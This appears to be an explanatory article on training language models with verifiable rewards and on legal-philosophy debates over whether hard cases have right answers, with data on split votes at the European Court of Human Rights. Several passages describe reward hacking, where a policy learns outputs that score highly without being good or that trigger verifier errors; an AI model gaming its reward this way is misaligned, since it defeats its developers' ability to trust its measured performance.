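# Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards in Law and Other Domains Without Determinate Answers

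## How verifiable rewards work and what they assume

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model answers a question, an automatic check marks the answer right or wrong, and the model receives a reward only if the answer is right. Over many thousands of questions, the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that were rewarded. Researchers developed the method on mathematics and programming, where a short program can confirm most answers. They have since applied it to medicine and law, where competent people who read the same material often disagree, and where it is sometimes unclear whether a right answer exists.

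### The training loop

Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as a short cycle of sampling several answers to each question, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and returning to the same questions.

1. The training software draws a question from a dataset. The question comes with an answer key, meaning a stored correct answer, or with a test that a correct answer must pass.
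2. The model writes several answers. Its choice of words is partly random, so the answers differ. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible outputs.
3. A verifier, usually a small program, extracts the final answer from each output and compares it with the key.
4. The verifier issues a reward, most often 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. This is a binary reward.
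5. A training algorithm changes the policy's internal parameters so that the better-scoring outputs become more probable.

The usual algorithm for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It grades each answer against the other answers to the same question. If the policy writes G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

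Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. A positive advantage makes the words of that answer more probable in future, and a negative one makes them less probable.

Lambert uses the example question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The answer key lists 77. Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are right.

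| Final answer | Number of outputs | How the policy reached it | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 2 | Added the eight primes correctly | 1 | +1.73 |
| 78 | 2 | Counted 1 as a prime | 0 | −0.58 |
| 75 | 1 | Left out 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 86 | 1 | Counted 9 as a prime | 0 | −0.58 |
| 58 | 1 | Left out 19 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 67 | 1 | Made a slip in the addition | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and an incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each incorrect one −√(p/(1 − p)). Correct answers get a larger advantage when they are rarer, so a single correct answer among eight would get 2.65. When all eight are right, or all eight wrong,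 every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect on the policy. Lambert notes in *Lecture 5* that many developers therefore screen their questions beforehand and keep those that the model gets right roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the time.

The full GRPO objective also restrains changes to the policy by limiting how much any single update can gain from shifting the probability of an output, and by adding a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of the model.

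Very little of what the policy wrote affects the reward. An answer of 78 scores 0, the same as 58, although it is much closer to the correct answer of 77. An output that left out 2 and 13 and counted 15 as a prime would also reach 77, and would earn the full reward of 1 despite its bad reasoning. The score also stays the same whether the policy gives its answer hesitantly or emphatically.

### From human preferences to automatic checks

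Developers first used reinforcement learning on language models mainly to align them with what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its scores serve as the reward. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost. Scoring an explanation means judging its clarity and completeness, and no answer is definitively correct. A preference reward can still work because it needs only a ranking of better and worse answers, whereas RLVR needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

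A verifiable reward takes little compute and, at least in mathematics, is hard to game. Reward models are easier to exploit because a policy can find outputs that score highly without being good, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

The idea of learning from correct answers predates the name RLVR. Lambert traces it in language models to systems of 2022 and 2023 such as STaR (the "self-taught reasoner"), which learned from their own reasoning when it led to a known answer. *DeepSeekMath* supplied the algorithm, GRPO, in February 2024. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question, so it doesn't need the extra "value" model that the older algorithm PPO has to train, which is often as large as the policy itself. In that paper, Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question but scored them with a learned reward model, so their experiment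 was not RLVR in the present sense.

*Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name RLVR in November 2024. It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned none. (The size of the reward would cancel out under GRPO, but *Tulu 3* used PPO.) Half of the roughly 30,000 questions were mathematical, and the other half asked for text that met constraints a program could check. Lambert recalls that the group had planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The final name covers more cases, because a verifier can work without a single stored answer. For example, many different programs can pass the same test of whether a function sorts a list.

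Two months later Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, combined GRPO with rule-based rewards on a large scale. Their model R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, writing 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and the output was properly formatted, and placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. To train the finished model, R1, on general requests, the team instead used preference-based reward models, but only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. They also wrote that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing.

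*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports that RLVR underpinned most open reasoning models by October 2026. Developers rarely use it alone. The training pipeline for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a 550-billion-parameter model, combines it with RLHF and learning from specialised teacher models, according to NVIDIA's guide to the pipeline. RLVR's best-known results still come from mathematics and code. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) notes that no comparable check exists for open-ended medical and scientific questions, and developers often have a second language model score these answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the question.

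### What the check takes for granted

A reward of 1 means "correct" only if the question has an answer, the answer key contains it (or the test encodes it), and the check detects it when the policy produces it.

Even in mathematics, verifiers often reject correct answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 stored answers without changing their mathematical meaning and ran the rewrites through four widely used verifiers. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8 to 95.2 per cent. Trivial changes, such as adding a full stop or a line break after the answer, caused many of the rejections. One verifier also accepted a wrong answer, 10,001 instead of 10,000, because it tolerated differences of up to 0.01 per cent. Xin did not train any models on the verifiers' verdicts, so these rates do not show how much such errors would harm training.

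Keys go wrong too. Gupta and Joshi report that faulty reference solutions affect 11 per cent of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

Training can still work when many of the rewards are wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, and the model still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85 per cent with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30 per cent. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, because a policy can learn to produce whatever triggers them.

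Gupta and Joshi describe these errors with two rates, the probability ρ⁺ that the verifier rewards a wrong answer and the probability ρ⁻ that it rejects a right one. If the verdict depends on nothing about the answer except whether it is right, the useful part of the training signal is multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. On a common mathematics test, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. Both rates assume that each answer is right or wrong independently of the verifier's verdict. Better software can lower them, but if a question has no right answer, the rates are undefined and there is no error to correct.

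### Three ways to lack a determinate answer

A question can have many acceptable answers and still suit RLVR, as a request for a sorting function does. RLVR becomes difficult when nobody can separate the acceptable answers from the unacceptable ones, which happens in law for at least three reasons.

*The answer exists but is unknown.* Suppose a statute bars any claim that a buyer brings more than six years after delivery. A fire has destroyed the delivery records, and no witness remembers the date. The claim was either in time or too late, but no one can find out which. A court would still decide the case using the burden of proof, the rule about who loses when a fact stays unproven. An answer key compiled from court judgments would then record who lost rather than whether the claim was late.

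*The accepted sources do not fix an answer.* Suppose a legislature exempted "books" from a sales tax in 1950 without defining the word, and a publisher now sells recordings of novels. No court has ruled on recordings, and lawyers on both sides concede that the wording, the precedents and the purpose of the exemption support either reading equally well. Until a court or the legislature supplies an answer, the question is indeterminate, meaning that there is no correct answer to discover. Legal philosophers dispute how often this happens, and some hold that the law, properly read, nearly always yields an answer.

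Experts sometimes disagree about whether the legal sources determine an answer at all. Suppose a constitution forbids "cruel" punishment and a prisoner has spent a year in solitary confinement. Some constitutional lawyers argue that the historical meaning of the clause settles the matter and permits the confinement. Others argue that the principle behind the clause settles it and forbids the confinement. A third group thinks the sources leave the choice to the judges. Recording "permitted" in the answer key means taking a side both on the punishment and on whether the law had already decided the matter. Recording "indeterminate" also means taking a side, since the first two groups think the law does supply an answer.

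Finding a lost delivery note would complete the answer key in the sales case, whereas no amount of research would do so in the tax case. In the prison case, even leaving the question out of the training set on the ground that it has no answer would adopt one party's view. In all three cases, the software compares the output with whatever the key contains and applies the same update formula as for the sum of the primes.

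The prison case is also a contested question, meaning that competent experts with the same material answer it differently. A question can be contested, indeterminate, or both. Experts can disagree about a question that has a right answer, in which case some of them are wrong. They can also agree, as the tax lawyers do, that the sources do not settle a question.

### Calibration and the expert distribution

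If a single stored answer is inadequate for such questions, a natural alternative is to use probabilities or shares. Two such measures are easy to confuse.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct (Fan, Gao and colleagues, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, 2026). In practice, "correct" means that the verifier marked the answer correct, so calibration depends on every assumption built into the answer key. It can only be assessed across many answers, not from a single one.

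The expert distribution is the share of a defined group of experts who would give each answer to a question. If 20 constitutional lawyers considered the solitary confinement case and 9 called it forbidden, 7 permitted and 4 open, the distribution would be 45, 35 and 20 per cent. The group has to be specified because prosecutors and defence lawyers might well divide differently. The distribution records only opinion, so if the question has a right answer, the 35 per cent who said "permitted" may have given it.

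The two measures can rank models differently. In a test set of questions like the prison case, the key's compiler might nearly always side with the lawyers who read the clause historically. A model that has learned this habit could answer "permitted" with 0.95 confidence each time and be well calibrated against the key, although only about a third of the experts share that view. A model that gave "permitted" a probability of 0.35 would match the experts but look badly underconfident against the key.

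## Whether legal questions have right answers

An answer key can state the right answer to the solitary confinement case only if there is one; otherwise it can only record somebody's decision. Legal philosophers have argued for most of a century about whether hard cases have right answers. Hard cases are those that well-informed lawyers cannot settle by applying a plain rule to agreed facts. Much of the modern argument goes back to an imaginary rule about a park.

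### Hart's core and penumbra

*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) uses a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park to explain why legal rules leave some cases unsettled. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, argued that people can give instructions in general words only if they agree on some standard instances, which make up a word's core of settled meaning. Around the core is a penumbra of cases that share some features of the standard instances and lack others. Deduction cannot settle these cases. "Vehicles must stay out; this is a vehicle; so it must stay out" is a valid argument, but logic does not supply the second premise. Someone has to decide whether a toy car counts as a vehicle, and take responsibility for the consequences.

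Hart cites a real example in his footnotes, *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court considered whether a law against taking a stolen "vehicle" across state lines covered an aeroplane. It held that the law did not, because the word makes ordinary people think of something that moves on land. Hart thought that a judge who picks the everyday meaning of a criminal statute, because that is fairer to the accused, is following a social policy, even though the decision can look mechanical.

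He later gave a second explanation, which depends less on the vagueness of words. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so cannot have settled aims for all of them. The lawmakers who banned vehicles from the park had cars and buses in mind, and preferred quiet to the convenience of drivers. They had not thought of an electric toy car, so they had not chosen between quiet and the pleasure of the children who ride in one. Research into their intentions would not uncover a choice they never made. Canons of interpretation, the rules lawyers use for reading statutes, cannot remove the problem either, because they also consist of general words that need interpreting.

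Judges therefore have discretion in the penumbra, but Hart thought they should have legal reasons for their decisions. A judge who extends the rule to toy cars should be able to point to resemblances that are legally relevant and close enough, but another judge could defend the opposite ruling in the same way. Some legal standards leave much more open from the start. If a legislature requires an industry to charge a "fair rate", some rates are clearly extortionate and others clearly too low to keep a firm in business. Hart denied that any rate between these extremes is uniquely correct, so a regulator can only reach a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests.

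The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that Hart's theory made interpretation largely a matter of finding the meaning of single words. His counterexample was a truck in perfect working order that a group wants to set up in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller thought that nobody could tell whether the rule covered this one without asking what the rule was for. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller was attacking Hart's idea of a core of clear cases and had little quarrel with the penumbra. Hart accepted part of the point in the introduction to his 1983 collected essays, writing that an obvious or agreed purpose can settle what the words leave open. This concession changes which cases count as clear, but it doesn't help with the toy car, because the purpose there is as unsettled as the wording.

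### Dworkin's case for right answers

Ronald Dworkin held that even in hard cases, one party usually already has a right to win before the judge rules. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The public is divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Very few of the legislators had the question in mind, and they now split evenly on it. Dworkin claims that the question of the contract's validity may still have a right answer.

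Dworkin starts with how lawyers use certain concepts. If a contract is valid, a judge has a duty, other things being equal, to enforce it, and if it is not valid, a duty to refuse. Liability and crime work in the same way. Lawyers assume that one or the other must hold, which logicians call bivalence. A critic might object that Tom's contract could be neither valid nor invalid but "inchoate", just as some men are neither young nor old, and that the judge would then be free to decide. Dworkin agrees that a legal system could include such a category. Judges already have this freedom when a statute sets a sentence of three to five years. But lawyers treat "not valid" as the negation of "valid", and they have no word for anything in between.

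Mik (2024) argues in *Caveat Lector* that open-ended legal questions have no single "legal ground truth". Mik quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who contrasted law with tennis, where the ball either hit the line or did not. Dworkin also uses tennis, but to make a different comparison, in which an umpire must call a serve "in" or "out", however hard the decision. Roberts stressed the need for judgement, but a decision that needs judgement can still have a right answer.

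Bivalence alone does not show what could make one answer right. The critique *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2024) treats the logical argument as an important first step, not the whole thesis. A critic can accept that there is no third category and still hold that neither "valid" nor "not valid" is true of Tom's contract, just as it may be a mistake to say either that a man on the border of middle age is middle-aged or that he is not.

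One reason for thinking so is that "sacrilegious" is vague. Dworkin replies that a vague word need not produce vague law, because lawyers also have principles about what vague statutes do. If, for example, a statute changes the law only in cases its words indisputably cover, Tom's contract remains valid. But judges may also be unsure which cases are indisputable. Dworkin grants this but answers that uncertainty about a boundary doesn't show that there is no boundary. Someone who already doubts that vague words have sharp boundaries has little reason to accept that answer.

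Another reason comes from legal positivism, a group of theories on which law exists only because of human acts such as enacting a statute. If no lawmaker has ever dealt with Sunday contracts, perhaps nothing makes either answer true. Dworkin responds with a game in which scholars discuss Dickens's character David Copperfield as if he were real. Under strict rules, they may assert only what Dickens wrote or implied, so many questions have no answer, such as whether David had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth. Under looser rules, they may also assert whatever best explains what David did and said. Most interesting questions then have answers, although the novel is unchanged. The question of David's blood type still has none, because nothing in the novel bears on it.

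Whether hard cases have right answers thus depends on which game lawyers are playing, and Dworkin thinks British and American lawyers play the looser one. On his account, a legal proposition is true if the theory that best justifies the settled law supports it more strongly than it supports its opposite. He judges theories on two measures. The first is fit, roughly how much of the settled law someone who believed the theory would have enacted. The second is political morality. If two theories fit equally well, the better one is the one that comes closer to the rights people really have. A question lacks a right answer only if two theories require different results and tie on both measures. Dworkin expects such ties to be extremely rare in a modern legal system, with its mass of statutes and decisions.

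*Law's Empire* (1986) turned this into a full theory, which Dworkin called law as integrity. He compares a judge to a novelist who adds a chapter to a book others began, and who must fit the earlier chapters while making the whole as good as possible. One of his main examples is the 1889 New York case *Riggs v. Palmer*. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The majority refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. The dissenting judge would have applied the statute as written. Dworkin points out that both opinions were arguments about what the law already required, and neither judge claimed to be filling a gap.

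### Why disagreement does not refute Dworkin

Competent lawyers can know every fact about Tom's contract and still disagree. Dworkin thinks the most influential argument against him is that neither side can prove its answer, so neither answer is true. He traces this argument to an assumption he calls the demonstrability thesis. According to the thesis, once all the relevant hard facts are known, a proposition can be true only if anyone who understands it would be irrational to deny it. By "hard facts" he means physical facts and facts about what people do and think.

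The thesis fails if there are any facts besides hard facts. If slavery is unjust whatever anyone thinks of it, for example, then people could agree on all the hard facts and still dispute at least one truth. Dworkin returns to the game rather than trying to prove that there are moral facts. The scholars disagree about Steerforth, but each can rank the arguments and recognise when an opponent has a serious one. A visiting philosopher who tells them that no answer is better supported than another is judging the strength of their arguments, and has to defend that judgement as they defend theirs.

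"There is no right answer" is therefore a third position in the dispute, and it needs its own argument, for example that the reasons on each side are exactly balanced. Disagreement between the other two sides does not establish it. For the same reason, Dworkin thinks that a search through law reports cannot show how common cases with no right answer are. Every judgment and every dissent in the reports argues that one side has the better case. Counts of how often judges disagree bear on other questions, but they do not show whether legal questions have right answers.

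A more serious objection is that Dworkin's two measures may have no common scale. Suppose one theory fits the precedents slightly better and the other is morally more attractive. The legal philosopher John Finnis compared the search for the best combination to a search for the English novel that is both shortest and most romantic. Eric Alston and William Lehr similarly argue that judges must sometimes weigh social interests that no common metric can compare (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, 2026). Dworkin acknowledges in *No Right Answer?* that such incommensurability could leave a case without an answer. He replies that nobody had yet shown that it does, but admits he has not ruled out that someone could.

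Twenty years earlier, Hart had considered and rejected a proposal like Dworkin's, that the aims guiding judges in the penumbra are already part of the law and judges discover them. He thought it simpler to say that law is incomplete and that judges complete it rationally by reference to social aims. He also argued that if every legal question were like those in the penumbra, rules would lose their settled core and could no longer control courts. Hart and Dworkin would expect much the same reasoning from a good judge in Tom's case, but Dworkin would say the judge recognises a right that Tom or Tim already had, while Hart would say that, if the case lies in the penumbra, the judge creates a right and applies it to something they did earlier.

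### Predictions, and methods that license two results

A client who signed a contract on a Sunday will care more about what a court will do than about this dispute. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, based his definition of law on that interest in his 1897 lecture "The Path of the Law", where he defined the law as prophecies of what the courts will in fact do. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) quotes a passage from 1881 in which Holmes wrote that judges' moral and political views, and even their prejudices, had shaped legal rules more than the syllogism had.

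On the prediction theory, "Tom's contract is valid" means roughly that a court would enforce it. The answer to a hard case can then be a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance of enforcement. The theory suits an adviser but not a judge, who cannot decide a case by predicting his or her own decision. It also implies that the highest court can never get the law wrong. Karl Llewellyn, a leading American legal realist of the 1930s, at first wrote that rules matter only because they help predict what judges will do. He later withdrew the statement. Hart records that Llewellyn came to call these "unhappy words", because law is also meant to guide and control officials.

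In the essays collected in *Naturalizing Jurisprudence* (2007), the philosopher Brian Leiter defends a version of legal realism that does not define law as prediction. He reads the realists as making a claim about the methods lawyers use to interpret sources such as statutes and precedents. In some cases, the accepted methods support more than one result, so the legal reasons cannot justify any of them as the only correct result. Leiter calls this rational indeterminacy.

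Llewellyn's illustration, published in 1950, lists 28 pairs of opposing canons of statutory interpretation. In one pair, the first canon requires courts to give effect to plain language, and the second makes an exception where a literal reading would lead to absurd results. In Elmer Palmer's case, the first favours the murderer and the second his relatives. Courts have similar room with precedents, because a later court may confine an earlier decision to its particular facts or read it as an example of a broad principle, and lawyers accept both techniques. Hart found legal questions open mainly where a word or an aim is unclear. The realists, as Leiter describes them, think a case can be open even when every word in the statute is clear, though Leiter limits this claim mainly to disputes that reach the appeal courts.

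Such cases can still be predictable. Herman Oliphant, another realist, studied decisions on promises not to compete, which courts enforced only sometimes. The judges' stated reasons did not explain the difference, but Oliphant noticed that courts tended to enforce promises made by the seller of a business to its buyer and to reject those made by an employee to an employer. A lawyer who knew this could predict a decision well, even if the official doctrine supported either outcome.

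Dworkin's natural reply is that lawyers also argue about which canon should prevail in a given case, and that this question may have a right answer. Leiter doubts that it does. When judges write as if they had discovered the answer in such a case, he thinks they are either mistaken about what they are doing or presenting a choice in respectable language. He accepts that this explanation implies many judges are mistaken or insincere, partly because he thinks disputes about the grounds of law are rare compared with the many questions on which lawyers agree.

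### Critical legal studies and the easy cases

Critical legal studies, a movement that began in American law schools in the late 1970s, extended the realists' doubts beyond the appeal courts. Its members argued that legal doctrine is built from opposing principles, with no neutral way to choose between them. In contract law, for example, courts generally refuse to enforce a promise if the other party gave nothing in return, but they may enforce it if the other party reasonably relied on it. The general rule expresses an ideal of self-reliance, and the exception an ideal of responsibility for others. Duncan Kennedy traced this conflict through private law in "Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication" (1976). In its radical form, the movement's thesis is that a skilled lawyer can always find a rule or a counter-rule to support the desired result, so legal materials never exclude any result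 and politics decides every case. Not all members went that far. In a 1986 essay, Kennedy imagined a judge who finds it very hard to justify the result he wants through legal argument.

Lawrence Solum answered the radical thesis in "On the Indeterminacy Crisis" (1987), partly by separating claims that the movement had conflated. He compared the set of all possible results in a case with the set of results that a judge can reconcile with the legal materials.

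- The law is determinate if the second set has exactly one member.
- It is underdeterminate if the materials exclude some results but leave more than one.
- It is indeterminate if they exclude nothing, so that the two sets are the same.

Dworkin's sentencing example and Hart's fair rate are both cases of underdeterminacy. In Dworkin's example, sentences of three, four and five years are all lawful, but ten is not. Both questions count as indeterminate in the broader sense that the sources fix no single answer, but a grader could still mark a ten-year sentence wrong. The distinction between underdeterminacy and full indeterminacy disappears when a question allows only "yes" or "no", because if the law leaves both answers open, it excludes none. A question-writer who asks only whether a regulator's rate was fair therefore discards information about which rates the law excludes.

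Solum argued that most objections to determinacy establish at most that law is underdeterminate in some cases. The radical thesis has to hold in all cases, but easy cases are common. For example, the US Constitution requires a president to be at least 35, so a 20-year-old is clearly ineligible. Kenneth Kress made the same point in "Legal Indeterminacy" (1989), concluding that the law is at most moderately indeterminate. Legal scholars mainly read the reports of appeals, which contain a far higher proportion of hard cases than legal life does because people rarely spend money on appealing a question whose answer is obvious. The existence of a counter-rule doesn't by itself prove indeterminacy either, since the law may fix where each rule applies.

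A defender of the radical thesis can respond that easy cases seem easy only because lawyers share assumptions. An advocate might argue that the framers chose 35 as the minimum age for a president as a rough measure of maturity, and that an exceptionally mature 20-year-old therefore qualifies. Solum replied that this kind of scepticism applies equally to every rule in any field, so it shows nothing special about law, and that it changes nobody's decisions.

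The easy-case argument defeats the claim that no legal question has a right answer, but it does not establish how many hard questions have one. It also means that the source of a training set matters. Heydari and Leowald suggest that deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules may leave no room for competing interpretations. Questions from these areas would mostly have determinate answers, while questions from appeal judgments would include many that Hart and Leiter would class as open.

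### What agreement shows

Lawyers agree about easy cases, but the critical legal scholar Joseph Singer argued in "The Player and the Cards" (1984) that such agreement may not show that the law determines the answer. Judges share customs and a professional outlook, which can make their decisions predictable even where the rules would allow a different result. If every judge in a city is fond of children, for example, all of them may admit toy cars to the park. They would agree because of that fondness, since the rule would also have let them exclude the cars.

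Later courts may also treat a unanimous decision as mistaken. In *Pace v. Alabama* (1883), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld heavier penalties for adultery between a black and a white partner than for adultery within one race. The Court rejected that reasoning in 1964. On Dworkin's account, the justices of 1883 could all have been wrong about the law of their own time. Someone who identifies law with what courts will do would have to say that the law changed between the two decisions.

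For Hart, agreement is more closely connected to determinacy, because plain cases depend on people generally applying a word in the same way. But he means agreement about classification, as when people agree that a car is a vehicle before they ask whether it would be good to let this one into the park. A case isn't in the core just because people agree on the result, as the judges who like children do.

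Showing that a question is indeterminate therefore takes different evidence from showing that it is contested. A survey can show that lawyers are split 60 to 40 on a question, but showing that the sources leave it open requires examining the statutes, precedents and accepted methods and arguing that they support both answers. Together, Singer's argument and Dworkin's reply to the demonstrability thesis imply that a survey alone cannot establish whether a question is indeterminate.

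### Precedents as rankings of reasons

Hart's account gives no formal test for when earlier decisions close a question that the words leave open. *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (Horty, 2011) addresses part of this gap. The philosopher John Horty asks how a decision on one set of facts can bind later courts that face different facts and still leave them some freedom. He develops a proposal by Grant Lamond and answers that a court ranks reasons when it decides a case. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty describes courts as building a shared priority ordering of reasons piece by piece. The theory is known as the reason model.

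When a court rules for one side because of a reason U, despite a set of reasons W for the other side, its decision ranks U above W (written U > W). U, alone or with further reasons for the same side, then outranks W and any part of W. A later court must not make a decision that reverses an existing ranking.

Heydari and Leowald illustrate the model with the park. A court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle because it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians (reason D). The court gave D priority over the fact that people use mopeds for recreation (reason R), so the precedent establishes D > R. Three more things then arrive at the gate. One is an ambulance, whose emergency function is a further reason (E).

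| Object | For "vehicle" | Against | Calling it a vehicle is | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorised scooter | D | R | required | Admitting it because of R would imply R > D, contradicting the moped case |
| Child's tricycle | none | R | forbidden | The court has no reason on which to base the prohibition |
| Ambulance | D | E | permitted | No precedent ranks D against E |

The scooter case has a right answer even if it is unclear whether a scooter is a "vehicle", because the moped decision supplies the ranking. The ambulance case has no right answer yet. The court can establish E > D by letting the ambulance in or D > E by keeping it out, and must then treat a fire engine with the same two reasons the same way. The right answer for the fire engine therefore depends on an earlier choice the court was free to make either way, so two towns with identical park rules could have opposite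 right answers.

Horty's model also shows how a court can avoid following a precedent without contradicting it. If the scooter's rider cannot walk, that adds a reason M against the prohibition. The moped case ranked D above R, but not above R and M together, so the court is again free to decide either way. Real cases nearly always differ in some respect, so much depends on which differences count as reasons, and the model takes the list of reasons as given. Whether a scooter with a top speed of 15 kilometres an hour is "dangerous to pedestrians" is much like the questions Hart placed in the penumbra.

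Heydari and Leowald, who want to train legal AI against formally encoded law, infer that the area that precedent leaves open may shrink as precedents accumulate. It will shrink if new cases mostly present old reasons in old combinations, but Hart's point about unforeseen facts suggests that they often won't. A case about delivery robots in the park, for instance, would raise reasons that courts have not ranked in any moped case.

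### What a stored answer to a hard case would be

Suppose Tom's contract becomes a training question with "invalid" as the reference answer. On Dworkin's view, that answer is a claim about what the law already requires. It is true or false before any court rules, and it could be false even if every judge in the country agreed with it. On Holmes's view, the answer is a prediction that a court will refuse to enforce the contract. It would need a place and a date, since courts differ and judges retire, and a probability would express it better than a single word.

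For Leiter, if accepted methods also support "valid", the entry records one of two legally defensible results. It may help a model predict what judges do, but it doesn't justify calling "valid" a legal error. In Horty's model, "invalid" can be a true statement of what the precedents require if they already rank the reasons in Tom's case. If they don't, the compiler has chosen an answer before any court has.

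Hart would also call it a choice if the case falls in the penumbra. Once a court with authority rules the contract invalid, that ruling makes the same entry a true statement of law. The radical version of critical legal studies holds that the choice is political, as are the choices behind entries that look easy. Alston and Lehr, in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, argue that using AI to decide hard cases moves political choice to the people who design and govern the system rather than removing it. If Hart or the critical scholars are right about Tom's contract, the compiler of the answer key is one of those people.

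## How often experts disagree, and how it is measured

Researchers can use court records to count how often judges disagree, even though it is debatable whether hard cases have right answers. In American federal courts, the share of cases with a dissent ranges from under 3 per cent in the courts of appeals to about 60 per cent in the Supreme Court. Much of that gap comes from how each court works, which cases reach it and what the researchers chose to count.

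### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It publishes how many judges voted each way on each alleged violation, so a judgment might find no violation of Article 6 by nine votes to eight. Three judges handle complaints covered by well-established case law. Others go to a chamber of seven, and a few go on request to a Grand Chamber of 17.

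*Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of these votes, SV-ECHR, which covers about 11,000 cases and 17,604 alleged violations of ten prominent articles. The judges split on 1,207 of the alleged violations, or about 7 per cent. In roughly 60 per cent of the split chamber votes, a single judge dissented from the other six. Some of these lone dissenters may be judges from the accused state. Earlier studies found that such judges dissent more often than their colleagues when the Court finds a violation.

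Xu and colleagues also divided the possible causes of disagreement into those in the case and those in the judges. In a case, the legal sources may support more than one outcome, the facts may be long and confusingly told, or the law may have no answer tailored to the social and political setting. Judges come from different legal cultures, hold different values and change their views over time. The researchers expected careless mistakes to be rare.

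To test some of these explanations, they used entropy to measure how evenly the judges split in each vote. If a share p of the judges finds a violation, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.41 for a vote of six to one, and 0.69 for an even split. They then compared cases with and without four features.

| Feature of the case | Source of disagreement it stands for | Mean entropy without the feature | Mean entropy with it |
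|---|---|---|---|
| The Court listed it as a "key case" | Unclear law | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| The accused state has a strong democratic reputation | Social and political context | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| The applicant belongs to a vulnerable group | Social and political context | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| The Grand Chamber decided it | Judges' values | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that context is more strongly associated with disagreement than unclear law is, but their evidence is thin. The Court picks its key cases after deciding them and may prefer those on which the judges agreed, so the list is a poor guide to which cases were legally unclear beforehand. The largest difference, for vulnerable applicants, has a reported p-value of 0.006, but the reported test statistic of −1.89 would ordinarily correspond to about 0.06. Averages near 0.5 are also possible only if the comparison left out unanimous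 votes, so the table shows how evenly judges split when they disagree but doesn't show what makes them disagree.

The same study tested whether a model's confidence follows the judges' votes. The researchers trained a small language model, LegalBERT, to predict violations from the facts of a case. They measured its calibration against the Court's decision and its distance from the vote, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the judges' vote shares. If six of seven judges find a violation and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the distance is about 0.36. They then tried two remedies. The first was temperature scaling, which pulls all of a trained model's probabilities towards the middle by a fixed factor. The second was training the model on the vote shares instead of on the Court's decision alone. The results below are multiplied by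 100, and lower is better.

| Model | Calibration error against the decision | Distance from the vote, all cases | Distance from the vote, split cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.8 | 26.2 | 41.0 |
| After temperature scaling | 3.0 | 36.6 | 28.3 |
| Trained on vote shares | 22.3 | 25.8 | 40.7 |

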